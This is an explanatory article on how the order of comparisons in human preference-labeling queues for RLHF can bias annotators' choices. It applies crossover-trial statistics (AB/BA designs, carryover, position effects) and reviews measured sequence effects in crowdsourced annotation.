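# Ordering comparisons in human preference labeling to measure and cancel sequence effects

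## Preference labels, annotation queues and crossover trials

Preference labeling is the collection of human judgments about which of two AI outputs is better. In each comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. AI developers use these choices to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and to rank models against each other. Annotators usually work through an annotation queue, an ordered list that can run to hundreds of comparisons, and what they have already seen and done can affect their later choices. The same problem occurs in crossover trials, experiments in which each subject receives several treatments in turn, and statisticians long ago developed methods to measure and cancel the effects of order.

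The same annotator can label the same comparison differently depending on where it falls in the queue. For example, an annotator might start with two comparisons about Python code. In the third, the prompt asks for help threatening an ex-partner, and one of the two responses complies. The fourth prompt asks which products to use on a blocked drain. Response A gives the steps straight away, while response B gives the same steps after a paragraph on fumes and chemicals that should never be mixed. The annotator is still thinking about harm after reading the threats, and picks B. If the drain question came second, right after a coding comparison in which the better response was the more direct one, the same annotator might well find B long-winded and pick A. The annotator could also pick A if the question came 180th, late in the afternoon, when they were skimming and choosing whichever response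 was shorter.

That example is invented, but people do change their minds about the same pair. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same response pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Second thoughts, mood and order could all contribute to the changes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues give one reason to suspect order. They argue that annotators often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations are uppermost in their minds. They expect this mainly for ambiguous or value-laden questions, and think that preferences are probably stable where one response is clearly better. The order effects they cite come from the general psychology of judgment, so applying them to annotation queues is an inference.

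### How labels train a reward model

Developers seldom train a language model on the labels directly in classic RLHF. They first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

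The log-odds of preferring A equal A's score minus B's. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats this formula as a model of a noisy human labeler. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With A ahead by 1, a vote for A adds 0.31 and a vote for B adds 1.31, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one. The language model then learns to produce responses that the finished reward model scores highly.

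Preference probabilities depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If an annotator grows harsher through the day and thinks a little less of everything, their ratings fall but their comparisons stay the same, because both responses lose the same amount. Most of the measured sequence effects in human labeling come from ratings and other judgments of single items, so they don't necessarily carry over to paired preferences. To change a comparison, an effect has to change the gap between the responses. Fatigue could shrink the gap (from 1 to 0.5, for example, which lowers the probability of choosing the higher-scored response from 73% to 62%), and a disturbing previous item could make the annotator favor one kind of response.

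The formula has no term for the queue. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs and the absence of annotator effects among the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions, and warns that these are often violated in practice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, relax the assumption by letting each score depend on the rater's state at the time. In the drain example, suppose A normally leads by 0.5, so 62% of annotators pick it, and coming after something threatening adds 1 to the cautious response's score. A then trails by 0.5 and its share drops to 38%. If half of the labels for this pair come after something threatening, A wins half the time overall, and the reward model will learn to score the two responses equally. The same shift would do much less damage to a pair with a gap of 3, lowering A's share only from 95%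 to 88%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that collecting more labels averages out rater-state effects if they are independent and center on a stable preference, but does not remove a persistent shift in one direction. They offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. One pathway they propose but have not measured is that workers rotate between safety labeling and preference ranking, and strain from the first affects their judgments in the second.

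### Side, position and predecessor

Three different things go by the name of "order" in a labeling project:

- Side is whether a response appears on the left or the right of the screen.
- Position is the place of the comparison in the annotator's queue: first, second, and so on.
- The predecessor is the comparison that the same annotator judged immediately before.

The closest precedent for separating them comes from survey research. In a forced-choice survey, respondents see profiles of two hypothetical people, such as immigrants or candidates for office, choose one, and then repeat this with new pairs. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) provides separate tests for effects of profile order within a pair, fatigue over the run of pairs, and carryover from earlier pairs. These correspond to side, position and predecessor, except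 that the paper's carryover assumption covers all earlier evaluations, not just the latest.

Randomizing the sides for each comparison is a common and sensible precaution, because it stops annotators' lean towards the left from favoring any particular model. But it doesn't change the order of the queue. The drain question is still fourth, after the threats, and an annotator who now prefers caution can pick the cautious response on either side. The only carryover that randomizing reduces is motor habit, such as pressing "left" again after pressing "left", because the habit no longer favors either response.

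Researchers can choose how to assign sides separately from how to order the queue. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models, randomized the side of each model independently for every sample, but randomized the order of the 200 comparisons only once for each group of annotators. If everyone in a group worked in that order, each comparison had the same position and predecessor for all of them, so a majority vote within the group could not average out the effects of either. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot responses, randomized the side and shuffled the queue separately for each participant. It also restricted each comparison's predecessor, but not its position, by never showing the same advertised entity twice in a row.

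An ordering can also balance the position of each comparison without balancing which comparison comes before it. Suppose all annotators work through the same circular list, each from a different starting point. Every comparison then appears early for some annotators and late for others, which evens out fatigue. But the drain question still follows the threats for every annotator except the one who starts with it.

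Outsiders often can't tell in what order an annotator saw the comparisons. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompts, the responses and the choice, often with a timestamp. Rater identities are unreliable, they report, and records of what a rater saw earlier are usually missing. Lambert lists as an open question how repetitive labeling shifts a person's preferences.

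### The crossover trial

In the simplest crossover trial, called the AB/BA design, a random half of the subjects receive treatment A and then B, and the other half receive B and then A. A parallel trial instead gives each subject only one treatment and compares the two groups.

A crossover trial needs fewer subjects than a parallel trial for two reasons. Each person is measured under both treatments, which by itself halves the number of people needed. Each person is also compared with themselves, so stable differences between people drop out. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (Koner, 2026) gives standard errors which imply that, if the variance between people is three times the variance within a person, a crossover trial without carryover reaches the precision of a parallel trial with an eighth of the subjects. Annotators also differ in stable ways, such as how much they like long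 answers, so the same logic favors giving each annotator several kinds of comparison over giving each kind to a different team.

The drawback is that order now matters. A position effect, which the crossover literature calls a period effect, is a change in the outcome with place in the sequence, whatever the treatment. For annotators, it could come from fatigue, practice, or calibration as they settle into the guidelines. Lambert describes contracts that deliver preference data in weekly batches over about six weeks, with the first weeks set aside for calibration. The glossary of *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* defines a carryover effect as the effect of a treatment "persisting into a subsequent period". In a queue, it is the influence of an earlier comparison on a later judgment.

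Counterbalancing deals with the position effect by arranging the orders so that each treatment appears equally often in each position, equally often after each of the other treatments, or both. AB/BA is the smallest case and does both. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which ten people receive both treatments. The measurement under A exceeds that under B by an average of 9.6 among the five who take A first, and by 7.8 among the five who take B first. With so few people, the gap may be chance. But if it is a position effect, with everyone measuring 0.9 higher in the first period, the difference is 0.9 too high in the first group and 0.9 too low in the second. Averaging the two differences cancels the effect and gives 8.7.

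Carryover is harder to cancel. If A and B have equal carryover effects, these cancel too. If one has a stronger effect than the other (differential carryover), the average is biased, and the AB/BA design gives little help in estimating the bias.

Medical researchers try to avoid the problem with a washout, a gap between treatments long enough for the first drug to leave the body. Koner observes that a washout cannot remove behavioral carryover, where the first treatment changes how the participant acts during the second. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) makes a similar point about subjects who try one programming technique and then another, because a washout would require them to unlearn the first. These subjects are closer to annotators than patients are. Only about 3% of the 67 experiments the paper reviewed included carryover in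 the statistical model. For annotators, a washout means a break or a filler task. A break may well restore attention, but the memory of a disturbing prompt could outlast it. Some changes never fade. Li and colleagues give vaccines as a case where a crossover trial is the wrong design, and learning from one comparison that a popular claim is false has a similarly lasting effect on an annotator.

### From trial to queue

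The terms of the trial translate to the queue as follows.

| Crossover trial | Annotation queue |
|---|---|
| Subject | Annotator |
| Period | Position |
| Treatment | Item type, such as coding or safety |
| Outcome | The choice between two responses |
| Washout | A break or filler task |

Part of this mapping has a precedent. *edibble* (2023), a paper on software for planning experiments, describes a study in which people rated compositions by beginners in Japanese. The researchers gave each rater a different reading order from Williams squares, a family of counterbalanced orders, to allow for carryover from one composition to the next. The rater is the subject, and the place in the reading order is the period. However, the raters judged single texts, and the treatments were ten compositions.

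Crossover trials usually compare few treatments in few subjects. *Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials* (Mills, Chan and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the crossover trials published in one month of 2000 and found that 72% used two treatments, with a median of 15 subjects. Each treatment has an outcome from nearly every subject. A labeling project, by contrast, has thousands of comparisons and a few labels on each. For the public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators judged each sample, and the researchers kept the three labels that agreed best.

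This is why the table equates a treatment with an item type and not with a single comparison. A queue of 200 comparisons has 39,800 possible ordered pairs of different comparisons. One annotator sees only 199 consecutive pairs, so covering every possible pair once would take at least 200 annotators. If the same comparisons are sorted into five types, there are only 25 ordered pairs of types, including each type followed by itself, and one annotator can supply about eight observations of each. The drawback is that a type is much less uniform than a drug at a fixed dose. A safety comparison may involve a graphic threat or a mild question about medication, and an estimate of carryover from "safety" averages over both.

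The outcomes also differ. Blood pressure in a crossover trial goes up or down, but a choice between two responses has no direction until an analyst assigns one, for instance by recording whether the annotator chose the more cautious response, or the longer one. That decision determines which effects the analysis can detect. Suppose a threatening comparison makes annotators more cautious on the next one, but the analyst records only whether they chose left or right. With the sides randomized, the cautious response is on the left half the time, so the analysis will miss the effect.

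## Measured sequence effects in human labeling

Researchers have measured sequence effects mainly in labels of tweets, translated sentences, web pages and faces. Most of the effects are small on average. An annotator's label tends to resemble the previous one in some tasks and to differ from it in others. For paired preferences, researchers have measured side bias but apparently not carryover.

### Mechanisms and their signs

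Suppose someone scoring translations from 0 to 100 has just given an excellent one 90, and the next is a mediocre one that would score about 50 on its own. Psychologists have several reasons to expect its score to differ from 50 when it follows the excellent one.

Contrast would lower the score, because the mediocre translation looks worse beside an excellent one. Assimilation would raise it. One form of assimilation is anchoring, in which the annotator starts from the 90 and adjusts down too little. Another is affective priming, in which a pleasant item makes the next one seem more pleasant. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that random outcomes should alternate more than they do, so an annotator who has just given a high score or a "yes" expects a low score or a "no" next. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, cite evidence of this fallacy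 among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

Calibration and fatigue affect labels over longer stretches. An annotator new to a task has not yet settled what deserves a 90, so early scores depend heavily on the few items already seen. A tired annotator looks for shortcuts and may repeat the last label or choose whichever answer takes the least checking.

| Mechanism | Label after a high score or a "yes" | Change over the queue |
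|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Lower | None predicted |
| Assimilation | Higher | May weaken with experience |
| Gambler's fallacy | Lower | None predicted |
| Calibration | Either | Largest near the start |
| Fatigue | Higher, if the shortcut is to repeat a label | Drift toward the easiest answer |

Contrast and the gambler's fallacy both predict a negative dependence between successive labels, so that dependence alone can't distinguish them. Contrast depends on how good the previous item was, while the fallacy depends on the label the annotator gave it. Fatigue is just as easy to mistake for assimilation, because a tired annotator who keeps pressing the same button produces runs of identical labels.

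### Dependence on the previous item

Mathur and colleagues looked for dependence between neighboring labels in four crowdsourced datasets. Their regression was

$$Y_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2\,\text{Gold}_t + \eta$$

where $Y_{i,t}$ is annotator $i$'s label for item $t$, $Y_{i,t-1}$ is the label the same annotator gave just before, Gold is a reference label, usually from experts, and $\eta$ is random noise. For yes-or-no labels they used the logistic version. If annotators judge each item on its merits, $\beta_1$ is zero. A positive $\beta_1$ means that labels resemble their predecessors, and a negative one means that they swing away.

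The dependence was negative in two binary tasks, one asking whether a second sentence followed from a first and the other asking which of two events happened earlier. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, $\beta_1$ was −0.17 for the first task and −0.57 for the second. If a worker answers "true" half the time after a "false", these coefficients imply a "true" answer after a "true" 46% of the time in the first task and 36% in the second. The dependence was significant only after the researchers filtered the workers, for instance by dropping those who gave the same answer throughout. The paper reports a positive coefficient (0.198) for all workers on the event task but describes it as negative in the text.

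Translation ratings showed an effect in the opposite direction. Workers used a slider to score how well each translation preserved the meaning of a reference text, in 12 batches of 100 with at least 15 workers per batch. For workers who passed the quality checks, $\beta_1$ was 0.030, meaning that a previous score one standard deviation higher was associated with a current score 0.03 standard deviations higher. The coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, which is consistent with calibration. For workers whom the original researchers had rejected for poor quality, the coefficient was 0.192 and did not decline over the batch.

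Mathur and colleagues also grouped the translations by whether the previous one had scored low, middling or high. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging several workers' scores only reduced the gap to 0.14 with five workers and 0.12 with fifteen, because all the workers on a batch saw the same order. The researchers expect little harm to the rankings of translation systems, since each system's output follows good and bad translations at random. But the scores of individual translations remain biased, and the researchers warn against using them to train automatic metrics. Reward models learn from individual items much as those metrics do.

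The 0.18 gap and the 0.03 coefficient are both imperfect estimates of carryover. The gap compares different translations, so some of it may come from which ones happened to follow the good ones. The coefficient is probably too low, because the reference label for the translation data was an average over workers who had seen the same order, so it already included any carryover they had in common. A coefficient of 0.03 would by itself produce a gap of only about 0.07 between the top and bottom thirds. Any positive dependence could also arise without one item influencing the next, because a worker who feels lenient for ten minutes gives similar scores to neighboring items.

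One way to avoid these problems is to show the same item after different predecessors. *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels* (Shen, Lapedriza and Picard, 2019) did this with computer-generated faces, which crowd workers rated on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. One group saw a given neutral face after two to four positive faces, and another group saw it after the same number of negative ones. Depending on the length of the run, 50% to 58% of the neutral faces got a higher average rating after positive faces than after negative ones, and 31% to 43% got a lower one. These results lean toward assimilation, but with about ten ratings per face in each condition, no single face showed a significant difference. Some faces were consistently rated lower after positive faces, as contrast predicts.

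Shen and colleagues also tried ten ordinary shuffled orders. In four of them, annotators rated neutral faces significantly higher when more of the faces just before them were positive. In two others, the correlation was negative and close to significant. Each order puts different neutral faces after the positive runs, so a single shuffle can give a misleading answer. Agreement between annotators was slightly higher when everyone shared one order (a kappa of 0.250, against 0.219 with five orders). The difference may be due to chance, but annotators who see the same preceding faces could well make the same mistakes, which would raise their scores on a quality check based on agreement.

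The largest body of evidence comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, analyzed production labels from trained and audited judges, who rated web pages from "bad" to "perfect". They tested for anchoring with over 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges. When a judge's first label in a session was "perfect", later "perfect" labels were 47% more common than usual. When the first label was "bad", later "bad" labels were 9% more common. Only "fair", which judges rarely used, did not follow this pattern.

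Lenient judges would produce much of this without any anchoring, since they are more likely both to start with "perfect" and to continue with it. Judges do differ, with a gap of 13 points on a 100-point scale between the 25th and 75th percentile judges. But the second label in a session was the most likely to match the first, and the chance of a match then declined until it leveled off some time after the tenth. Stable leniency would not cause that decline, so the decline is better evidence of carryover than the totals are.

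### Why the signs disagree

The answer format probably explains part of the disagreement. A yes-or-no task encourages annotators to expect a balance of answers, and the gambler's fallacy depends on that expectation. A slider with few marks gives them little to compare against except the last score, which makes anchoring more likely.

Search-relevance studies disagree even though their tasks are similar. Thomas and colleagues describe one experiment in which the first twenty documents on a topic were all of high, medium or low quality. Judges who started with good documents scored the next 28 about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale than judges who started with bad ones, which is a contrast effect. In another experiment, judges saw documents in pairs, and those who saw a "perfect" one first were more likely to call the second "perfect" as well. Thomas and colleagues suggest that judges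 start from what they have just seen and adjust for the differences they notice. They adjust too little when the differences are hard to see, but obvious differences can produce contrast. It also seems plausible that twenty excellent documents set a standard that a single one doesn't.

The distance between ratings may also matter. In the fourth dataset that Mathur and colleagues analyzed, workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive they were overall, so six other ratings separated one anger score from the next. No single emotion showed significant dependence. The combined data gave a coefficient of −0.03, which disappeared among the better workers. However, the dataset had only 1,000 ratings per emotion, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

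The mix of annotators also affects the sign of $\beta_1$. Workers who give every item the same answer push $\beta_1$ upward, and enough of them in a binary dataset can hide a real negative dependence among the other workers.

These mechanisms can operate at once, and a regression coefficient measures only their net effect. If half the items in a task produce contrast and half produce assimilation, the average effect can be zero even though many individual labels shift. An average near zero is therefore not evidence that order doesn't matter, and the sign of the effect in translation ratings can't be assumed to hold for preference labels. Analysts need separate estimates for different kinds of preceding item, because the effect can vary with what came before. The crossover literature calls this differential carryover.

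### Drift over a batch, a session and a campaign

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, measured a position effect in 44,550 labels of tweets. Prolific annotators each labeled a batch of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive. The overall rates were about 30% for hate speech and 56% for offensive language. Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the cause, but their data can't test this, and annotators growing used to offensive material would produce the same decline.

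The evidence is weaker than one would expect from so many labels. All 15 annotators of a batch saw the tweets in the same order, so the decline could have occurred because the later tweets happened to be milder. The published standard errors are about what 44,550 independent labels would give, but the 15 labels on a tweet tend to agree. If the correlation between any two of those labels is 0.3, the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large. The hate-speech slope would then be 1.7 standard errors from zero, and the offensive-language slope 2.5.

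*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment that produced these labels, which allows a more convincing comparison. The experiment randomly assigned annotators to one of five versions of the task. In one version, they marked hate speech in all their tweets, then went through the same tweets again to mark offensive language. Another version reversed the two passes. Annotators marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that pass came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the share fell from 33.5% to 31.8%. These drops could come from fatigue or from having already answered a different question about every tweet, but not from milder tweets, because both groups labeled the same ones. Screen layout had a larger effect than order, as putting both questions on one screen instead of two lowered the share of offensive-language labels from 58.8%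 to 51.6%.

At Bing, scores rose by 0.013 points per label on the 100-point scale, or about 2.6 points over 200 labels. As a session went on, judges also worked faster and their scores varied less. Thomas and colleagues think that tired judges assume a page is adequate instead of checking it. Fatigue may therefore explain both the rise at Bing and the decline in the tweet labels, if "good" is the easy answer for a web page and "no" is the easy answer for a tweet.

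Time of day affected scores more than session length did. Average scores ranged from 3.8 points below the mean at night to 2.7 above it in the early afternoon, even in a model that allowed for differences between judges. Scores also rose over daytime sessions but fell over nighttime ones. Judges were not randomly assigned to hours, so the reasons some worked at night may explain part of the effect. Even so, the 50th label of a morning session is clearly not equivalent to the 50th of a night session, so an analysis of position needs to account for the time of each label as well as its place in the session.

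Thomas and colleagues found that repeated exposure also has a cumulative effect. Each time a judge saw another page from the same website, the score rose by about half a point, so the fifth page scored about 2 points more than the first. They attribute this to familiarity, but popular sites are more likely to appear a fifth time and may simply be better. Their model, as described, accounts for differences between judges but not between sites.

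Two small studies from 2026 suggest that annotators' standards can change more between days than within them. In one, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, an analysis of a rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators marked examples as annoying or not, in random order. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the items. The other's was flat within each batch but rose between two batches labeled on different days, from 5.6% to 10.0% for text from 2026 papers.

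In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students who labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Runs of identical labels also grew longer, averaging 1.4–1.5 labels in training and 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret these runs as a sign that the students were labeling automatically, although a more lopsided mix of tweets would also lengthen them. Labeling speed did not predict agreement, but the time between the students' labels did. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute and 0.65 for tweets they labeled more than a day apart. The 0.98 looks too high, because all three labeled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, which means they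 were probably working in step and may have conferred.

### Paired preferences

Side bias is the best-measured order effect in paired judgments. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained judges two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a white background and the other had a neon green background that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% of judges preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Experienced judges were much less susceptible. In over 50,000 judgments of about 5,000 pairs, being on the left raised preference by about 2%. The test statistic suggests this is a relative gain, from roughly 49.5% to 50.5% of choices.

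*Fragile Preferences* (2025), a study of order effects in language models, distinguishes between using the side to break a tie when there is no clear preference and letting the side distort a real preference. Tie-breaking could easily account for the experienced judges' one-point effect. It explains the green page result less well, because that page was plainly worse, unless many of the novices weren't reading at all.

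Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had 75 crowd workers each judge 15 pairs of AI answers twice, with the sides reversed the second time. In 20% of pairs, workers chose the answer on one particular side both times. (Koo and colleagues report only the side with the higher figure.) Random clicking would give about 25%. The 20% isn't good evidence of side bias, because ordinary inconsistency can produce it. Someone with no side bias who picks their favored answer 72% of the time will choose the left answer both times in 0.72 × 0.28, or about 20%, of pairs.

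As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of carryover from one comparison of language-model outputs to the next. Teachers' comparisons of pairs of essays, or votes on public sites where users compare chatbots, might yield one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that annotators will increasingly favor unconditionally validating responses as they see more distressing content, but only developers and their contractors have the data to test this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also give an example with assumed numbers. If a fifth of the labels come from annotators whose altered state shifts their choices by 15 percentage points, an evenly matched pair ends up with a score gap of 0.12.

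Ghafouri and colleagues list consistency across presentation orders among four checks that a preference dataset should pass, but their experiments on existing data test only consistency over time and across wordings. One annotator in their data scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The more widely used preference datasets seldom have the same person judge an output twice, so even consistency over time can't be checked in them. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when researchers swapped the preferences they had just expressed. This is further evidence that preferences depend on the circumstances in which people give them, but it doesn't measure the effect of an earlier comparison.

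Any effects on annotation queues therefore have to be inferred. The time-of-day effect should mostly cancel within a pair, but the effect of familiarity might not. If the Bing effect is real, an annotator who has read forty responses in one model's style could come to favor that style over a less familiar one. The gambler's fallacy could make annotators alternate between left and right, but this would not favor either model if sides are randomized. The event-ordering task most resembles a preference comparison because workers chose between two options, and it had the strongest negative dependence of the tasks that Mathur and colleagues studied.

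None of these studies measured anything close to carryover of a criterion, where, for example, an annotator stays cautious on a question about drains after seeing a threatening prompt. If such carryover exists, close calls are the most susceptible to it, and annotators are already least consistent on those. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found so little consistency in its "slightly better" judgments that it tested models only on the "much better" ones.

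## What a two-period crossover can and cannot identify

The AB/BA crossover is the simplest experiment that might measure carryover between paired preferences. Suppose researchers want to know whether annotators favor the longer of two responses more often in safety comparisons (type A) than in coding comparisons (type B). Each annotator judges one comparison of each type. A random half start with A, and the rest start with B.

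### The model and its four means

The standard model for this design, which Koner sets out, is a sum of six terms:

$$Y = \mu + \pi_{\text{position}} + \tau_{\text{current}} + \lambda_{\text{previous}} + S + e$$

The outcome $Y$ is whether the annotator chose the longer response. The overall average is $\mu$, the effect of coming first or second is $\pi$, and the effect of the current item type is $\tau$. The carryover from the previous type is $\lambda$, which is zero at the first position. $S$ is the annotator's stable taste for long responses, and $e$ is noise. Random assignment makes $S$ and $e$ average zero in both groups, which leaves four expected means.

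| Order | First comparison | Second comparison | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | $\mu + \pi_1 + \tau_A$ | $\mu + \pi_2 + \tau_B + \lambda_A$ | $\tau_A - \tau_B + \pi_1 - \pi_2 - \lambda_A$ |
| B then A | $\mu + \pi_1 + \tau_B$ | $\mu + \pi_2 + \tau_A + \lambda_B$ | $\tau_A - \tau_B - \pi_1 + \pi_2 + \lambda_B$ |

The last column compares each group of annotators with itself. Averaging its two entries gives the pooled estimate. The position effects cancel, and what remains is

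$$\tau - \frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad \text{where } \tau = \tau_A - \tau_B \text{ and } \lambda = \lambda_A - \lambda_B$$

The pooled estimate therefore equals the treatment effect minus half the differential carryover.

Suppose annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time in type A and 50% in type B, and that A adds 6 percentage points to the rate in whatever follows it. Assume also that B has no carryover and position has no effect.

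| Order | First comparison | Second comparison | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 60% | 56% | 4 points |
| B then A | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The pooled estimate is 7 points, although the true difference is 10. The difference in the first comparisons alone is correct, 60 − 50 = 10, because nothing came before them. If A instead lowered the next choice by 6 points, the pooled estimate would be 13. If A and B both added 6 points, the two differences would be 4 and 16, which again average 10. Carryover that is the same for both types is indistinguishable from a position effect, so it cancels in the same way.

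### Three explanations for the same numbers

An analyst sees only the four percentages, and carryover isn't the only thing that could have produced them.

| Explanation | How it produces 60, 56, 50 and 60 | True lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Carryover | A adds 6 points to the next choice | 10 points |
| Interaction between type and position | Annotators drift toward longer responses in coding (from 50% to 56%) but not in safety | 10 points at first, then 4 |
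| Difference between groups | Annotators who started with A like long responses 3 points more than the others do, and everyone likes them 3 points more at the second position | 7 points |

All three explanations fit perfectly because, as Koner explains, four means contain only three independent differences. The treatment effect and the position effect use up two, leaving one for everything else. Statisticians call effects that share a single difference aliased. More annotators would make the four percentages more precise, but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Separating the explanations takes more positions or more orders, such as extra groups that see A twice or B twice.

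The correct estimate is 10 points, from the first comparisons alone, if the cause is carryover, but 7 points, from pooling both periods, if the groups differ. Random assignment keeps group differences small in large samples, but it can't prevent unequal dropout. If some annotators quit because distressing safety comparisons come first, those who remain in that group may have had different preferences from the other group from the start.

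The four means from a two-period crossover can reveal little about carryover, even in a trial with hundreds of participants. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023) reanalyzes REACH, an HIV-prevention trial in which 247 young women and adolescent girls used a monthly vaginal ring for six months and a daily pill for another six, in random order. A participant who starts with the ring, which needs no attention for a month, may then find a daily pill especially burdensome. High adherence was 7.6 points more common with the ring than with the pill in the first period and 8.4 points more common in the second. Shi and Ye conclude from this small gap that carryover is unlikely to have changed the result much. But with about 124 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 0.8-point gap is at least 17 points (assuming that people who adhere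 in one period are not less likely to adhere in the other), so the trial could easily have missed a differential carryover larger than the treatment effect.

### Testing for carryover first

In 1965 the statistician James Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure for deciding whether to pool the two periods. The analyst first adds up each person's two outcomes. Both groups receive both treatments and go through both periods, so any difference between their average totals estimates the differential carryover. In the example, the average totals are 116 and 110, a difference of 6. If the difference is statistically significant, the analyst compares the groups on the first period alone. Otherwise, the analyst pools both periods.

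This test is weak because it adds up each person's outcomes, which keeps the stable differences between people that subtraction would remove. If the variance between people is three times the variance within a person, Koner's formulas give the carryover estimate a standard error 5.3 times that of the pooled estimate. Grizzle recommended a lenient 10% significance level to compensate, but even at that level, if carryover biases the pooled estimate by two of its own standard errors, the test detects it in only about 20% of trials. A 95% confidence interval around a pooled estimate with that much bias contains the true effect only 48% of the time.

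Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that the procedure also misleads when there is no carryover. Suppose the group that starts with A happens to contain more people who like long responses. Their totals are high, so the test for carryover comes out significant. The analyst then falls back on comparing the two groups at the first position, where A's estimated advantage is too high for the same reason. With the variances above and no real effects, the fallback gives a false positive about 44% of the times the analyst uses it. This raises the false-positive rate of the whole procedure from the nominal 5% to about 9%.

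According to Koner, Stephen Senn suggested in 1996 that the two-stage procedure could be corrected by multiplying the two significance levels. After a 10% test for carryover, the fallback test would then have to be significant at 0.5% instead of 5%. This controls false positives, but few studies would have enough first-period data to reach that level. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, calls the two-stage procedure unacceptable and complains that it is still in use more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

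Freeman recommended a Bayesian analysis by Andy Grieve, in which the analyst states in advance how much carryover to expect. Koner notes that if the analyst claims to know nothing about carryover, the estimate of the treatment effect is just the first-period difference. If the analyst is certain there is no carryover, it is the pooled estimate. This method makes the assumption about carryover explicit, but the estimate still depends on it.

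Ridha, Crutch and colleagues (2018) used the two-stage procedure in the *DONIPAD study*, a dementia trial that gave 18 patients donepezil and a placebo for 12 weeks each, with a two-week washout in between. Patients who took donepezil first scored 22.6 on a cognitive test at the start and 25.1 after the washout, while those who took the placebo first went from 23.9 to 23.7. The researchers treated this as evidence of carryover and analyzed only the first period, where they found a 2.0-point benefit (95% interval −0.1 to 4.5). But the donepezil-first group had started lower, so part of its gain could be regression toward the mean. In that case, the first-period analysis would exaggerate the benefit, because it also measured change from the start.

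Most medical researchers don't test for carryover. In the 83 glaucoma trials that Li and colleagues reviewed, 10% of reports mentioned a test for it, while 99% used data from more than one period. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease* (2023) found no evidence that any of 36 AB/BA trials had controlled for carryover. Four of them reported a nonsignificant test, which is weak reassurance because such tests have low power.

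### When equal carryover is enough

Pooling can give the correct average effect even when there is carryover. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, study survey experiments in which each respondent answers two versions of a question in random order. They prove that pooling works whenever average carryover is the same in both orders. Individual respondents can have carryover of any size, and both averages can be far from zero. The result holds however the data are distributed and whatever the relative size of the two groups. If the groups differ in size, however, the analyst has to give each group's average difference equal weight. A simple average over all respondents, as in a paired t-test, leaves some of the position effect in the estimate.

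Their main example uses data from 453 people who rated their support for spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor" on a three-point scale. The word "welfare" lowered support by 0.28 points in the pooled data. Pooling cut the standard error to 0.033, from 0.070 with the first answers alone. Liu and Zhang then simulated a carryover effect by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers of one group. The carryover test was not significant in either the original or the altered data.

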